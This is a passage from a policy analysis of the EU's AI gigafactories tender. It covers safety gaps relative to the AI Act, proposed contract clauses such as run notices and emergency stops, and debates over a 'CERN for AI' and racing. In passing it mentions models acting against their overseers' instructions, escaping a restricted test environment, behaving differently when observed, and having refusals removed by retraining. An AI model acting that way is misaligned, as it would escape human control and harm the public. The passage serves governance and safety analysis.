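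A more modest goal would be to develop the world's best open model. European companies could download it and run it in their own data centres, and no foreign government could then withdraw it. Chinese developers now lead in open models with less computing than the American companies, so a well-funded European developer may be able to achieve this if it has the use of most of a site like AION's.

A gigafactory can be credited with producing a frontier developer only if the developer also had no comparable alternative. If Mistral caught up using its own data centres, Europe would have a frontier developer, but the gigafactories would have contributed little. The same would be true if Mistral rented part of a gigafactory only because it was cheaper than building another hall. The clearest success would be a company other than Mistral that had the researchers, the data and some paying customers,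 but could not borrow enough to build its own site.

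## What the plan says about the safety of AI models

A frontier model could do harm no matter who owns the site where it was trained. It might break into computer networks, help an amateur make a biological weapon, or act against the instructions of the people responsible for it, which researchers call loss of control. The gigafactory documents contain many requirements on security and trust, but hardly any concern harms of this kind.

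The InvestAI announcement and the AI Continent Action Plan are policy statements and impose no duties on the companies that will run the sites. Such duties would have to come from the regulation of January 2026, the tender specifications or the framework contract that each winning consortium will sign. The model contract is a separate annex to the specifications, so a safeguard missing from the specifications could still be in the contract.

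### Six meanings of security and trust

In the regulation and the specifications, the passages on safety, security and trust have five different meanings. A sixth, the one that matters most for frontier models, is missing:

| Meaning | What the documents ask for |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A certified information-security system (or certification under way), compliance with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and a plan for encryption that can resist quantum computers |
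| Data protection | Compliance with EU privacy law, encryption, logs that reveal tampering, tested backups |
| Protection from foreign access | Data and core operations under EU jurisdiction, screening of users |
| Physical security | Controls from the perimeter to the individual rack, fire detection, separate halls |
| Lawful use | Compliance with the AI Act, audit tools, filters on finished AI services |
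| Dangerous capabilities and loss of control | No explicit requirement |

The tender's most promising statement about model safety is that a gigafactory "must be a facility of secure and trustworthy AI". EuroHPC JU asks bidders to meet this requirement with the same protections against foreign law and control that make up its sovereignty rules. Bidders must also describe "trustworthiness measures", which are about securing data and systems. A site could meet all these requirements and still train a model that gives anyone instructions for making nerve gas.

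In the tender, trustworthiness is mostly a property of the data centre, but "trustworthy AI" has had a wider meaning in EU policy. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and included human oversight and technical safety among its requirements.

"Dual-use" has changed meaning in a similar way. In discussions of AI risk, a dual-use model is one that can help both vaccine researchers and people who want to poison others. EuroHPC JU uses the term for sensitive work that a customer brings to the site, such as defence research or simulations of critical infrastructure. The operator must then add stronger cybersecurity and physical protection. These measures protect the work from outsiders but do not address the harm it could cause them.

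The passages closest to model safety are about Layer 3, the finished AI services for public bodies and small firms. For this layer, EuroHPC JU wants "AI guardrails", safety compliance tools and ways to audit compliance with the AI Act. Guardrails are usually filters that check a user's requests and a model's responses. They can stop a town hall's chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but a developer that rents chips to train its own model would not have to use them. Anyone with a copy of a model could also run it without the filters.

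In the preamble to the regulation, the Council of the European Union credits the EU with "setting guardrails" for AI. It also expects the next frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities, and concludes from this that Europe needs more processors. The regulation's articles set no conditions on what those models may be able to do. Its only reference to "dual-use risks" is in the tasks of a new advisory group on quantum technologies.

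In one article, the Council of the European Union allows EuroHPC JU to give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, which it would choose through an EU-wide competition. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe, but the article does not require a safety test first. The omission matters more for open models than for others because developers cannot take back a model's weights (the parameters that make up the finished model) after publishing them.

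### What safety is worth in the scoring

Two parts of the scoring touch on safety. The table compares them with the marks for the speed of the chips:

| Criterion | Most it can add to the final score (out of 100) | Minimum needed to stay in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of service, including cybersecurity and trustworthiness | 3 | 1.8 |
| Layer 3 services, including guardrails and audit tools | 6.25 | None |
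| Speed in training and running models | 3 | 2 |

Most of the points in the first two rows are unrelated to dangerous models. Under quality of service, evaluators consider nine elements of security and trustworthiness, which share three points with user support. Three elements refer to the effects of foreign laws, and one mentions the AI Act along with two cybersecurity laws. None concerns what a model can do. An excellent bid can gain only 1.2 points over one that barely passes, about what a bidder would lose by charging 5% more than the cheapest rival.

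For Layer 3, EuroHPC JU lists eight kinds of service but does not divide the points among them. Three concern trust: guardrails, safety compliance tools and auditing. If all eight carried equal weight, those three would be worth about 2.3 points. The other five include a choice of ready-to-use models and support for AI agents.

Bidders also earn marks for software that complies with the AI Act, but these marks are weak evidence of safety, since the act puts few duties on a company that only hosts computers. Software also scores better under this criterion if it is suitable for developing frontier models, so EuroHPC JU evidently expects developers to build such models at the sites.

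### Five safeguards and where they are missing

Proposals for governing large training runs often include five safeguards: informing someone outside the company about the run, testing the model for dangerous capabilities, protecting the weights from theft at the site, giving safety researchers computing time, and giving an authority the power to stop the run. The regulation and the specifications provide only part of this.

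The plan covers protection of model weights best. Weights are files, so the general rules on encryption, access and tamper-evident logs help to protect them. EuroHPC JU also wants customers to keep exclusive control of their AI models, and it rewards confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip works on it. But it does not specify what kind of attacker the site must withstand, and a criminal gang is much easier to stop than a foreign intelligence service. It also does not ask for independent experts to try to steal a model before a frontier developer starts using the site.

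Neither document requires an operator to report a large training run to a safety authority. The public buyers would know about the largest runs in the computing time they buy, because they must agree with the operator on any undivided block of chips. For private customers, who will use most of the capacity, the Public Governance Body monitors the types of users and must approve some foreign contracts. It could know that a company had rented 20,000 chips without knowing that the company was using them to train a frontier model.

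The plan includes no tests for dangerous capabilities. All the benchmarks in the tender measure the machines' performance, such as how long they take to train a known model or how many words they produce per second.

The plan reserves no computing time specifically for safety research. The Council of the European Union requires EuroHPC JU to reserve some of the EU's hours for EU-funded research and to give that research priority in scheduling. A safety project could apply for those hours but would compete with work on medicines, materials and climate models.

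The documents also do not explicitly give any authority the power to halt a training run because the model appears dangerous. Operators will probably be able to halt runs, since EuroHPC JU already gives bidders credit for delaying non-urgent training jobs when the electricity grid is under strain. The grid-flexibility measure that includes this credit is worth at most 0.2 points in the final score.

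### The AI Act as the answer

Supporters can reply that none of this belongs in a tender for computing time, because the AI Act governs model safety and covers models sold in the EU wherever developers train them. If EuroHPC JU wrote its own safety rules for seven sites, developers could avoid them by renting elsewhere, and European operators would lose customers with no gain in safety. EuroHPC JU is also a supercomputing body that has had trouble filling its posts, so the necessary expertise fits more naturally in the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

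This is a good argument, and the act does cover much of what the tender leaves out. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model if it has similar capabilities. When EU negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, very few models had passed the threshold. A gigafactory could pass it within days. With the same assumptions as for the training runs in the previous section, a full-scale large site would need

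10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

| Computing used | H100-equivalents | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large site, full scale | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 1.4 days |
| Medium site, full scale | 75,000 | 3.9 days | 1.9 days |
| Large site, Phase 1 | 40,000 | 7.2 days | 3.6 days |
| Medium site, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| Undivided block of public hours, large site in Phase 1 | 11,100 | 26 days | 13 days |

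With 16-bit numbers, such a run takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost €14 million at €2.00 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but a project with 28 chips, the average on EuroHPC JU's supercomputers, would need about 28 years to complete the run.

The act puts the duties on the "provider", the company or institution that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, though open models are exempt from that duty if they pose no systemic risk. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also

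- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

The act leaves the methods fairly open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a provider to show that it complies with the act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model against it, and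 send the AI Office a report when they release the model. They also commit to protecting unreleased weights from theft. Mistral has signed the code, while Meta has refused.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $1 billion, which Mistral hopes to reach, the maximum would be about $30 million.

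Four of the five safeguards therefore exist in some form for a commercial developer selling in Europe. The AI Office learns about the model, the developer tests it and protects the weights, and the Commission can keep it off the market. The fifth, computing time for safety research, has no equivalent in the act.

### Why the host has so few duties

The operator of a gigafactory would usually not be a provider under the AI Act, which regulates those who develop, supply or use AI. A company that only rents out chips does none of these. This is sensible because the host may not know whether a customer is training a chatbot or simulating proteins, and customers would not want it to inspect their unreleased products. Also, only the developer can change the training data or the model's design.

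The operator can take on duties through Layer 3. If it sells an AI service under its own name, it may become the provider of that service, and if it retrains a model extensively, it may become the provider of the model. NIS2 also requires it, as a data-centre and cloud company, to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents to national authorities. A theft of model weights could be such an incident, but the report would not necessarily go to the AI Office.

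American policymakers have tried to involve hosts more directly. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers. A full-scale large gigafactory would be right at that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers buying enough computing to train a very large model and to be able to shut down their jobs, but the governor vetoed it. Both measures defined duties for hosts, but neither was in force long enough to show whether those duties work.

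### What falls between the two regimes

The AI Act applies to models based on where they are sold, not where they are trained. A developer that trains its models at an EU-backed site in Spain but sells them only in Texas may therefore not have to comply with the act's rules for models. This could happen because the sites' commercial capacity is open to foreign customers. Screening users would help if a contract threatened the EU's strategic interests or security, but operators do not have to ask whether a customer tests its models.

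The act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. It exempts AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although EuroHPC JU invites bidders to support such work. A national defence ministry may have its own safety rules, but for a university consortium training a very large model on publicly funded computing time, the conditions attached to that time might be the only specific safety rules.

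The rules also leave a gap for companies that modify existing models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A customer that downloaded an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could spend nearly three days retraining it on a full-scale site, perhaps removing its refusals to help with weapons, without taking on a provider's duties. Removing refusals often takes far less computation, so even a much lower threshold would miss some cases.

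Even when the act clearly applies, the AI Office depends on developers to report their own models. A developer that plans properly will know well in advance that its training run will pass 10^25 operations, but it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and a full-scale site could reach that threshold in three days. A careless or dishonest developer might not notify the Commission at all. The site's operator would have billing records showing millions of chip-hours on one cluster, but the act would not require it to send them to the AI Office.

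The Commission's clearest powers apply to the sale of a model, which may be too late. A thief could steal the weights during training, or a model could escape its restricted environment during testing. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so a provider should manage such risks from then on. But the AI Act contains no explicit power to order a data centre to stop a computing job, and writing back and forth with the developer would be too slow to help much in an emergency.

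### What a contract could add

EuroHPC JU and the governments are the sites' first large customers, so they can ask for things that the AI Act does not. The regulation gives them a basis for doing so. The Council of the European Union requires the agreement with each site to allow "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect the EU's interests and security. It also lets the Governing Board set the conditions for using the EU's hours, with specific rules for projects related to security. If the framework contract does not already contain them, these clauses would fill most of the gaps:

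| Clause | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | The operator tells the AI Office when a customer books enough computing to pass 10^25 operations |
| Named responsible developer | The customer states who will test the model, even if it will never go on sale in the EU |
| Protection of weights | Independent experts try to steal a test model, and the operator reports any real theft to the AI Office |
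| Emergency stop | The operator saves and suspends a job when a named authority orders it to |
| Research time | Safety researchers get a fixed share of the public hours |

A notice could be simple because the operator already counts chip-hours for billing. A sensible trigger would be 3.5 million H100-hours on one connected cluster, enough to reach the threshold with 8-bit numbers. An average EuroHPC project uses about 7% of that in a year, so the clause would not burden small users. It would also work with confidential computing, because the operator needs to know only how much computing a customer uses, not what the job contains.

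Running a popular model can use as many chip-hours as training one, so some notices would be false alarms. Resold capacity is a harder problem, because an American cloud company with 20,000 H100-equivalents would pass the trigger about once a week. The AI Office would learn almost nothing from a notice that named only the company, so the company would have to report its customers' large runs. EuroHPC JU already requires user screening to cover resold capacity, which sets a precedent for this. A developer could still avoid triggering a notice by splitting a run across several sites or clouds.

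An emergency stop would cost more, because suspending every job on a full-scale large site would lose about €4.8 million a day in sales at €2.00 per chip per hour. Someone would also have to compensate the customers if the alarm proved false. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a short pause should lose little work. The clause should still name the authority, the grounds for a stop and a quick route of appeal, because without these a customer could reasonably fear that a government would use a stop in a trade dispute.

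Giving researchers 5% of the public hours in Phase 1 would be comparatively cheap, at about €20 million a year. It would provide around 1,150 H100-equivalents, enough for about 40 projects of average size. Researchers could use them to test open models or to study how models behave when they detect that they are being observed.

Timing limits what EuroHPC JU can still do. A consortium accepts the model contract when it bids, and bidding for the larger sites has closed. Adding substantial duties to those contracts now could lead to complaints from the bidders. Adding duties would be easier for the medium-sized sites, where bidding is still open, although a major change might require another extension. For all the sites, the Governing Board can attach conditions to the EU's own hours, but these would not apply to private customers, who are the most likely to train a frontier model. EuroHPC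 JU's successor could also negotiate further clauses in the contracts for Phase 2.

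## Whether another frontier developer would make AI safer

Safety clauses in the contracts could make a European frontier developer more careful, but the world might still be safer without another developer. Some people think a new one would limit the power of the few leading American companies. Others expect it to make the competition more reckless and put dangerous models in more hands. Still others think Europe should have publicly backed computing, but only with safety conditions. Much of this debate is about public computing or AI competition in general, so applying it to the gigafactories takes some inference.

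### A check on private power

*European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) calls the concentration of power in AI a major risk. When a few companies control the leading models, governments, hospitals and businesses come to depend on those companies' technical choices, prices and business models. The paper proposes "public AI", meaning systems that everyone can use on equal terms, that serve public goals, and over which the public has real control through oversight, funding or ownership. The centrepiece would be a family of open models that anyone could download.

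The best safety argument for another frontier developer is that it could make AI easier to scrutinise. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a democratic countermodel to private dominance*, corporate control of computing, data and models makes it hard for public bodies to evaluate AI independently or reproduce a developer's results. The foundation supports keeping at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the leading ones. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that publishing a model is not enough, because few organisations can afford to run it, train it further and oversee its use. Public computing would let a university or regulator examine a model that it could otherwise only download. These are general arguments for public computing, not endorsements of the gigafactories.

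Tarkowski and Sieker treat AI as a "normal technology" with far-reaching but gradual effects, and think that warnings about existential risk distract from how AI already works in practice. They worry more about disinformation, bias and dependence. Open models help with some of these problems. But if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, publishing it would offer that help to everyone, no matter who paid for the training.

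When it launched the plan, the European Commission promised that every company, "not only the biggest players", would have access to large-scale computing. Advocates of public AI are unconvinced. Tarkowski and Sieker think the AI Continent Action Plan lacks the public mission needed for its investments to serve the common good. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) warns that public money could end up subsidising the largest companies if they become tenants of the gigafactories.

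### More competitors and more places to go wrong

Lawfare argues against racing in general because it rewards speed over caution and encourages developers to take shortcuts. Racing may not even secure a lead, because rivals copy AI methods, reverse-engineer products and "distil" models (train new models on an existing model's answers). A company that races ahead therefore tends to help its competitors advance too.

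Governments may race too. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, says AI could plausibly match or exceed people at most economically useful mental work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that this could intensify competition and coercion between countries. *Europe between DeepSeek and Trump*, in IPS Journal, objects to the race metaphor for Europe because it suggests that the winner takes everything, which leads to panicked decisions.

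For a new European developer, the argument would be roughly that a company that is behind has a strong reason to shorten its safety testing, and that its model weights give thieves another target. Any agreement to slow down or withhold a dangerous capability would also have to include the new developer, which may be the least willing to stop, since stopping would leave it in last place.

The risk of theft can be put into a simple formula. If each of *n* developers has the same independent chance *p* of losing a model's weights in a given year, then

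chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer had a 5% chance of theft, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23% with five developers and 26% with six. If the sixth had weaker security and a 10% chance, the total would rise to 30%. Half of the risk it added would then come from its weaker security and could be avoided.

The theft of a European model would add little danger if thieves could download an equally capable one for free. Chinese developers publish strong open models, so a European developer well behind them would have few dangerous secrets to steal. But supporters of a European developer want it to approach the frontier, and the risk would grow as it did.

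### A CERN for AI

The most detailed plan for public computing with safety conditions is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes an institution to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and apply the results to social problems. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is close to the headline figure for the gigafactories, but it would pay for a research institution with its own staff and programmes.

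A research programme would go through four steps:

1. A prospective director spends three months refining the idea and defending it.
2. The institution's leaders place the programme in a lower or upper security tier.
3. Lower-tier work usually goes to a network of universities and companies. Upper-tier work, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers, almost always stays with an in-house team.
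4. After five to seven years, the institution passes on the results, usually by publishing them or licensing them to companies.

The institution would at first publish its most advanced models openly. If models became too risky for that, it would license the weights to approved companies. If models raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and let customers use them only through its own service.

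A safety framework would set capability thresholds in advance. If a model passed a threshold in synthetic biology, for example, the institution might have to monitor the model's use more closely and protect its weights better. A separate plan would specify when the institution's own governance had to become stricter.

At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and designs with mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. If nearly the whole budget went on computing and staff, a quarter would be about €7.5–8.8 billion over three years. Some of that would pay for reducing ordinary errors, but it would still be a very large safety budget, and the gigafactory tender has no equivalent.

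The racing objection applies to this institution too, because the Centre for Future Generations wants it to eventually be able to advance the most powerful AI systems in the world. The Centre hopes that a good public example would start a "race to the top" on safety, but it has no comparable institution to point to, and it acknowledges that little research exists on how to design institutions for advanced AI.

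*Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, includes a smaller proposal to give the AI Office a computing fund for evaluating frontier systems and to use the AI factories to test what a CERN for AI might look like. The fund would improve supervision without requiring Europe to train a frontier model.

### What became of the comparison with CERN

Von der Leyen's programme for a second term, published in July 2024, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. In February 2025, the European Commission listed the research council separately and compared the gigafactories to CERN instead. Von der Leyen called them a "public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI".

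At that point the comparison was mainly about access. The Commission planned for all European scientists and companies to be able to develop the largest models openly and collaboratively. It also planned to finance the sites with both grants and equity, which could have made the public a part-owner.

By July 2026 the plan no longer closely resembled CERN. In the tender, EuroHPC JU does not mention CERN when it explains the gigafactories' purpose, ownership and financing. It describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" in which the public sector is an anchor customer. Researchers and small firms still get computing time, and a consortium can still build across borders. But the promise of open development has largely disappeared. The law allows free computing time for open frontier projects, but EuroHPC JU assures customers that their "proprietary AI models" will stay under their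 exclusive control.

| | Proposed CERN for AI | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Make general-purpose AI trustworthy and apply it to social problems | Supply computing to industry, researchers and public bodies |
| Ownership and control | Member countries govern, companies advise | Consortia build and operate, public bodies buy time and must approve some major changes |
| Openness | Open models at first, with tighter access as the danger grows | Each customer decides for its own models |
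| Security | Rises with what the models can do | Protects sites and data, with extra measures for sensitive work |
| Research agenda | Its own programmes, with at least 25% of resources for foundational research | No common agenda, users bring their own projects |

Hoos and Irgens argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that nothing in the Commission's initiatives resembles CERN. They sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, which attributes CERN's success to six features: an international treaty; independence from industry, with only public funding; a governing body with a scientist and a political delegate from each country; stable long-term funding; a single physical centre; and visiting researchers who take their knowledge home. The gigafactories have industrial operators, up to seven sites and firm public funding for only five years of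 service. Hoos and Irgens are right that the gigafactories differ from CERN, though the laboratories they represent would probably benefit from a real CERN for AI.

But their case is mostly about sovereignty and talent, and copying CERN exactly would not make AI safe. Chatham House notes that CERN has historically focused on fundamental science, not technical standards. CERN's founding convention also keeps it out of military work and requires it to make its results public. Publishing everything is reasonable in particle physics, but an AI laboratory that did so would give away its most dangerous models. The Centre for Future Generations therefore departs from the CERN model by proposing to restrict access to some work.

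The original idea of a research council survives in another EU scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). *RAISE the bar*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests that RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designed it properly. A gigafactory could then supply some of the computing while a separate institution set the research agenda.

### Another developer or only more customers

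On present evidence, the gigafactories will probably add customers before they add a frontier developer, because the first sites will be small by frontier standards and Mistral is building its own data centres.

If no new developer appears, there is much less reason to hope that the gigafactories will check American companies, or to fear that they will add another competitor to the race. The sites might still help the leading developers a little. If American developers rented half of the seven sites' combined Phase 1 capacity, they would get 110,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 6% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, which is too little to change the pace of the race much.

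Capability could also spread less visibly, through hundreds of smaller users who adapt open models. Advocates of public AI would count this as a success because more people could shape the technology. People worried about misuse would point out that users can remove a model's safeguards with the same computing power. This disagreement would remain even if Europe never trained another frontier model.

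### Whether a follower speeds up the leaders

No one has reliably measured how much a trailing developer affects the companies ahead of it. The best-known case is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 because it performed well and reportedly cost little to train. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and said his company would bring forward some releases.

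That is direct but weak evidence of an effect. OpenAI had already said that its next model, o3-mini, was a couple of weeks away. OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate, their data-centre project, the day after R1 came out, and a project of that size takes months to plan. The American companies were already racing one another. Mistral has trailed them since 2023, and there is no obvious case of a leading company changing its plans because of Mistral.

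A follower could have more influence through what it publishes. For example, if the European model design Dragon still needed less computing for very large models, American developers could adopt the method and apply it to far more chips than any European company has. Openness, one of the main things public-AI advocates want from European developers, therefore conflicts with slowing the race.

A careless developer that trails the leading companies could also weaken their safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to say that it may relax its own requirements in some circumstances if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rival does not have to be in the lead. If other companies take the same approach, a European developer with poor safeguards could make the leaders less careful without making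 them faster. This is a good argument for attaching safety conditions to public support, although it rests on OpenAI's stated policy, not on a case in which the company has relaxed its requirements for this reason.

The racing objection therefore gets stronger as the European plan becomes more successful. American companies can probably ignore a developer almost three years behind in computing, but they would find that much harder if it were six months behind and giving its models away.

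### Whether public ownership brings better oversight

The gigafactories are a poor test of public ownership because public bodies will only buy computing time, not own the facilities. Any say they have over a private customer's model will therefore come from contracts and the law.

Supporters of a CERN for AI argue that a public institution has less reason to rush a product to market and can be more open about its risks. The Centre for Future Generations wants whistleblower protections, public safety assessments and disclosure of capabilities, including those of models still in training. These measures are sensible, but a law or a purchase contract could also impose them on a private company.

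State ownership can get in the way of oversight. The Soviet state owned, ran and supervised the Chernobyl nuclear plant, so it had strong reasons to play down the reactor's faults. One example does not prove that public ownership is worse, but it shows why the owner and the regulator should be separate. The Centre for Future Generations also warns that national governments might favour projects that benefit their own industries, and wants to keep them out of daily decisions.

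The EU already has a mild version of this conflict of interest. The Commission helps fund and govern the gigafactories, and its AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Commission also chose the EUROPA consortium to build an open European model. If training that model takes more than 10^25 operations, the AI Office will have to judge the risks of a model that the Commission selected and supported. Independent evaluators could make that judgement more credible.

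Good supervision also depends on hiring people who understand the models. The Centre for Future Generations praises Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, for cutting through red tape. It says the AI Office has struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical talent. The Centre recommends setting up a CERN for AI as a joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC JU, but warns that EuroHPC JU has had trouble filling its posts. It wants the new institution to be free to pay competitive salaries and to hire without strict nationality rules.

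So far, the case that public ownership improves AI safety relies almost entirely on argument rather than evidence. There is better evidence that overseers need staff, access to models and independence from the project, none of which requires the public to own a data centre.

### Whether capacity buys influence over safety rules

In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel call a CERN for AI the EU's best chance of getting "a seat at the table" of global AI development. This is plausible because a government with its own developer can make credible proposals about how to train models safely, and can threaten to do without foreign models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, claims more narrowly in *AI preparedness* that research on AI safety would give Europe the technical credibility to influence global standards.

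Others want Europe to gain bargaining power by hosting data centres instead of building models. Frederike Kaltheuner, a critic of the Europe 2031 proposals, describes a plan to host 15% of the world's AI computing in Europe by 2031. Much of that capacity would run models in partnership with American cloud companies, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. Countries such as Germany, France, Britain, Canada and Japan would also negotiate together. The gigafactories would contribute little to the 15% target, and guaranteed access to American models is not the same as influence over how safely American companies build them.

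The EU's record suggests that it can influence safety rules without much computing power. It agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when it had almost no frontier capacity. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later signed the code of practice, including its chapter on safety and security, and they had good reason to because they wanted to sell to hundreds of millions of Europeans. Meta refused to sign, which shows that the size of the market gives the EU only limited power. IPS Journal says that the threat of American retaliation makes European digital law harder to enforce, and nobody has yet tested whether having more computing power at home would help.

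Having a developer of its own can also make a government less keen on strict rules. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which other AI products are built, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. In July 2025 Mistral joined dozens of other European companies in asking the Commission to delay important parts of the act by two years. These two episodes are limited evidence, but they are among the most direct on this question, and they suggest that a European frontier developer could weaken Europe's advocacy for AI safety rather than strengthen it.

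Britain has a cheaper way to gain influence. Its AI Security Institute has tested leading American models before their release under voluntary agreements, although no British-owned company trains models at the frontier. The institute gained this access through its expertise and working relationships with developers. The EU could seek similar access, particularly now that its AI Office has legal powers to demand it, and could use some of the gigafactories' public computing time for the testing.

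Lawfare describes a middle course for Europe called "AI latency", the ability to build or deploy AI quickly if foreign supply fails. Countries would keep enough specialists, computing and practical experience to deploy open models or train a "good enough" model somewhat below the frontier. Willing countries could start without waiting for all of Europe to agree, provided each had a national open-source laboratory, a strong AI company or something equivalent. Compared with trying to match the American leaders, this better suits the likely size of the gigafactories and gives those leaders less reason to hurry. But the quickest version depends on other developers continuing to publish capable models, and people worried about misuse may want them to stop.
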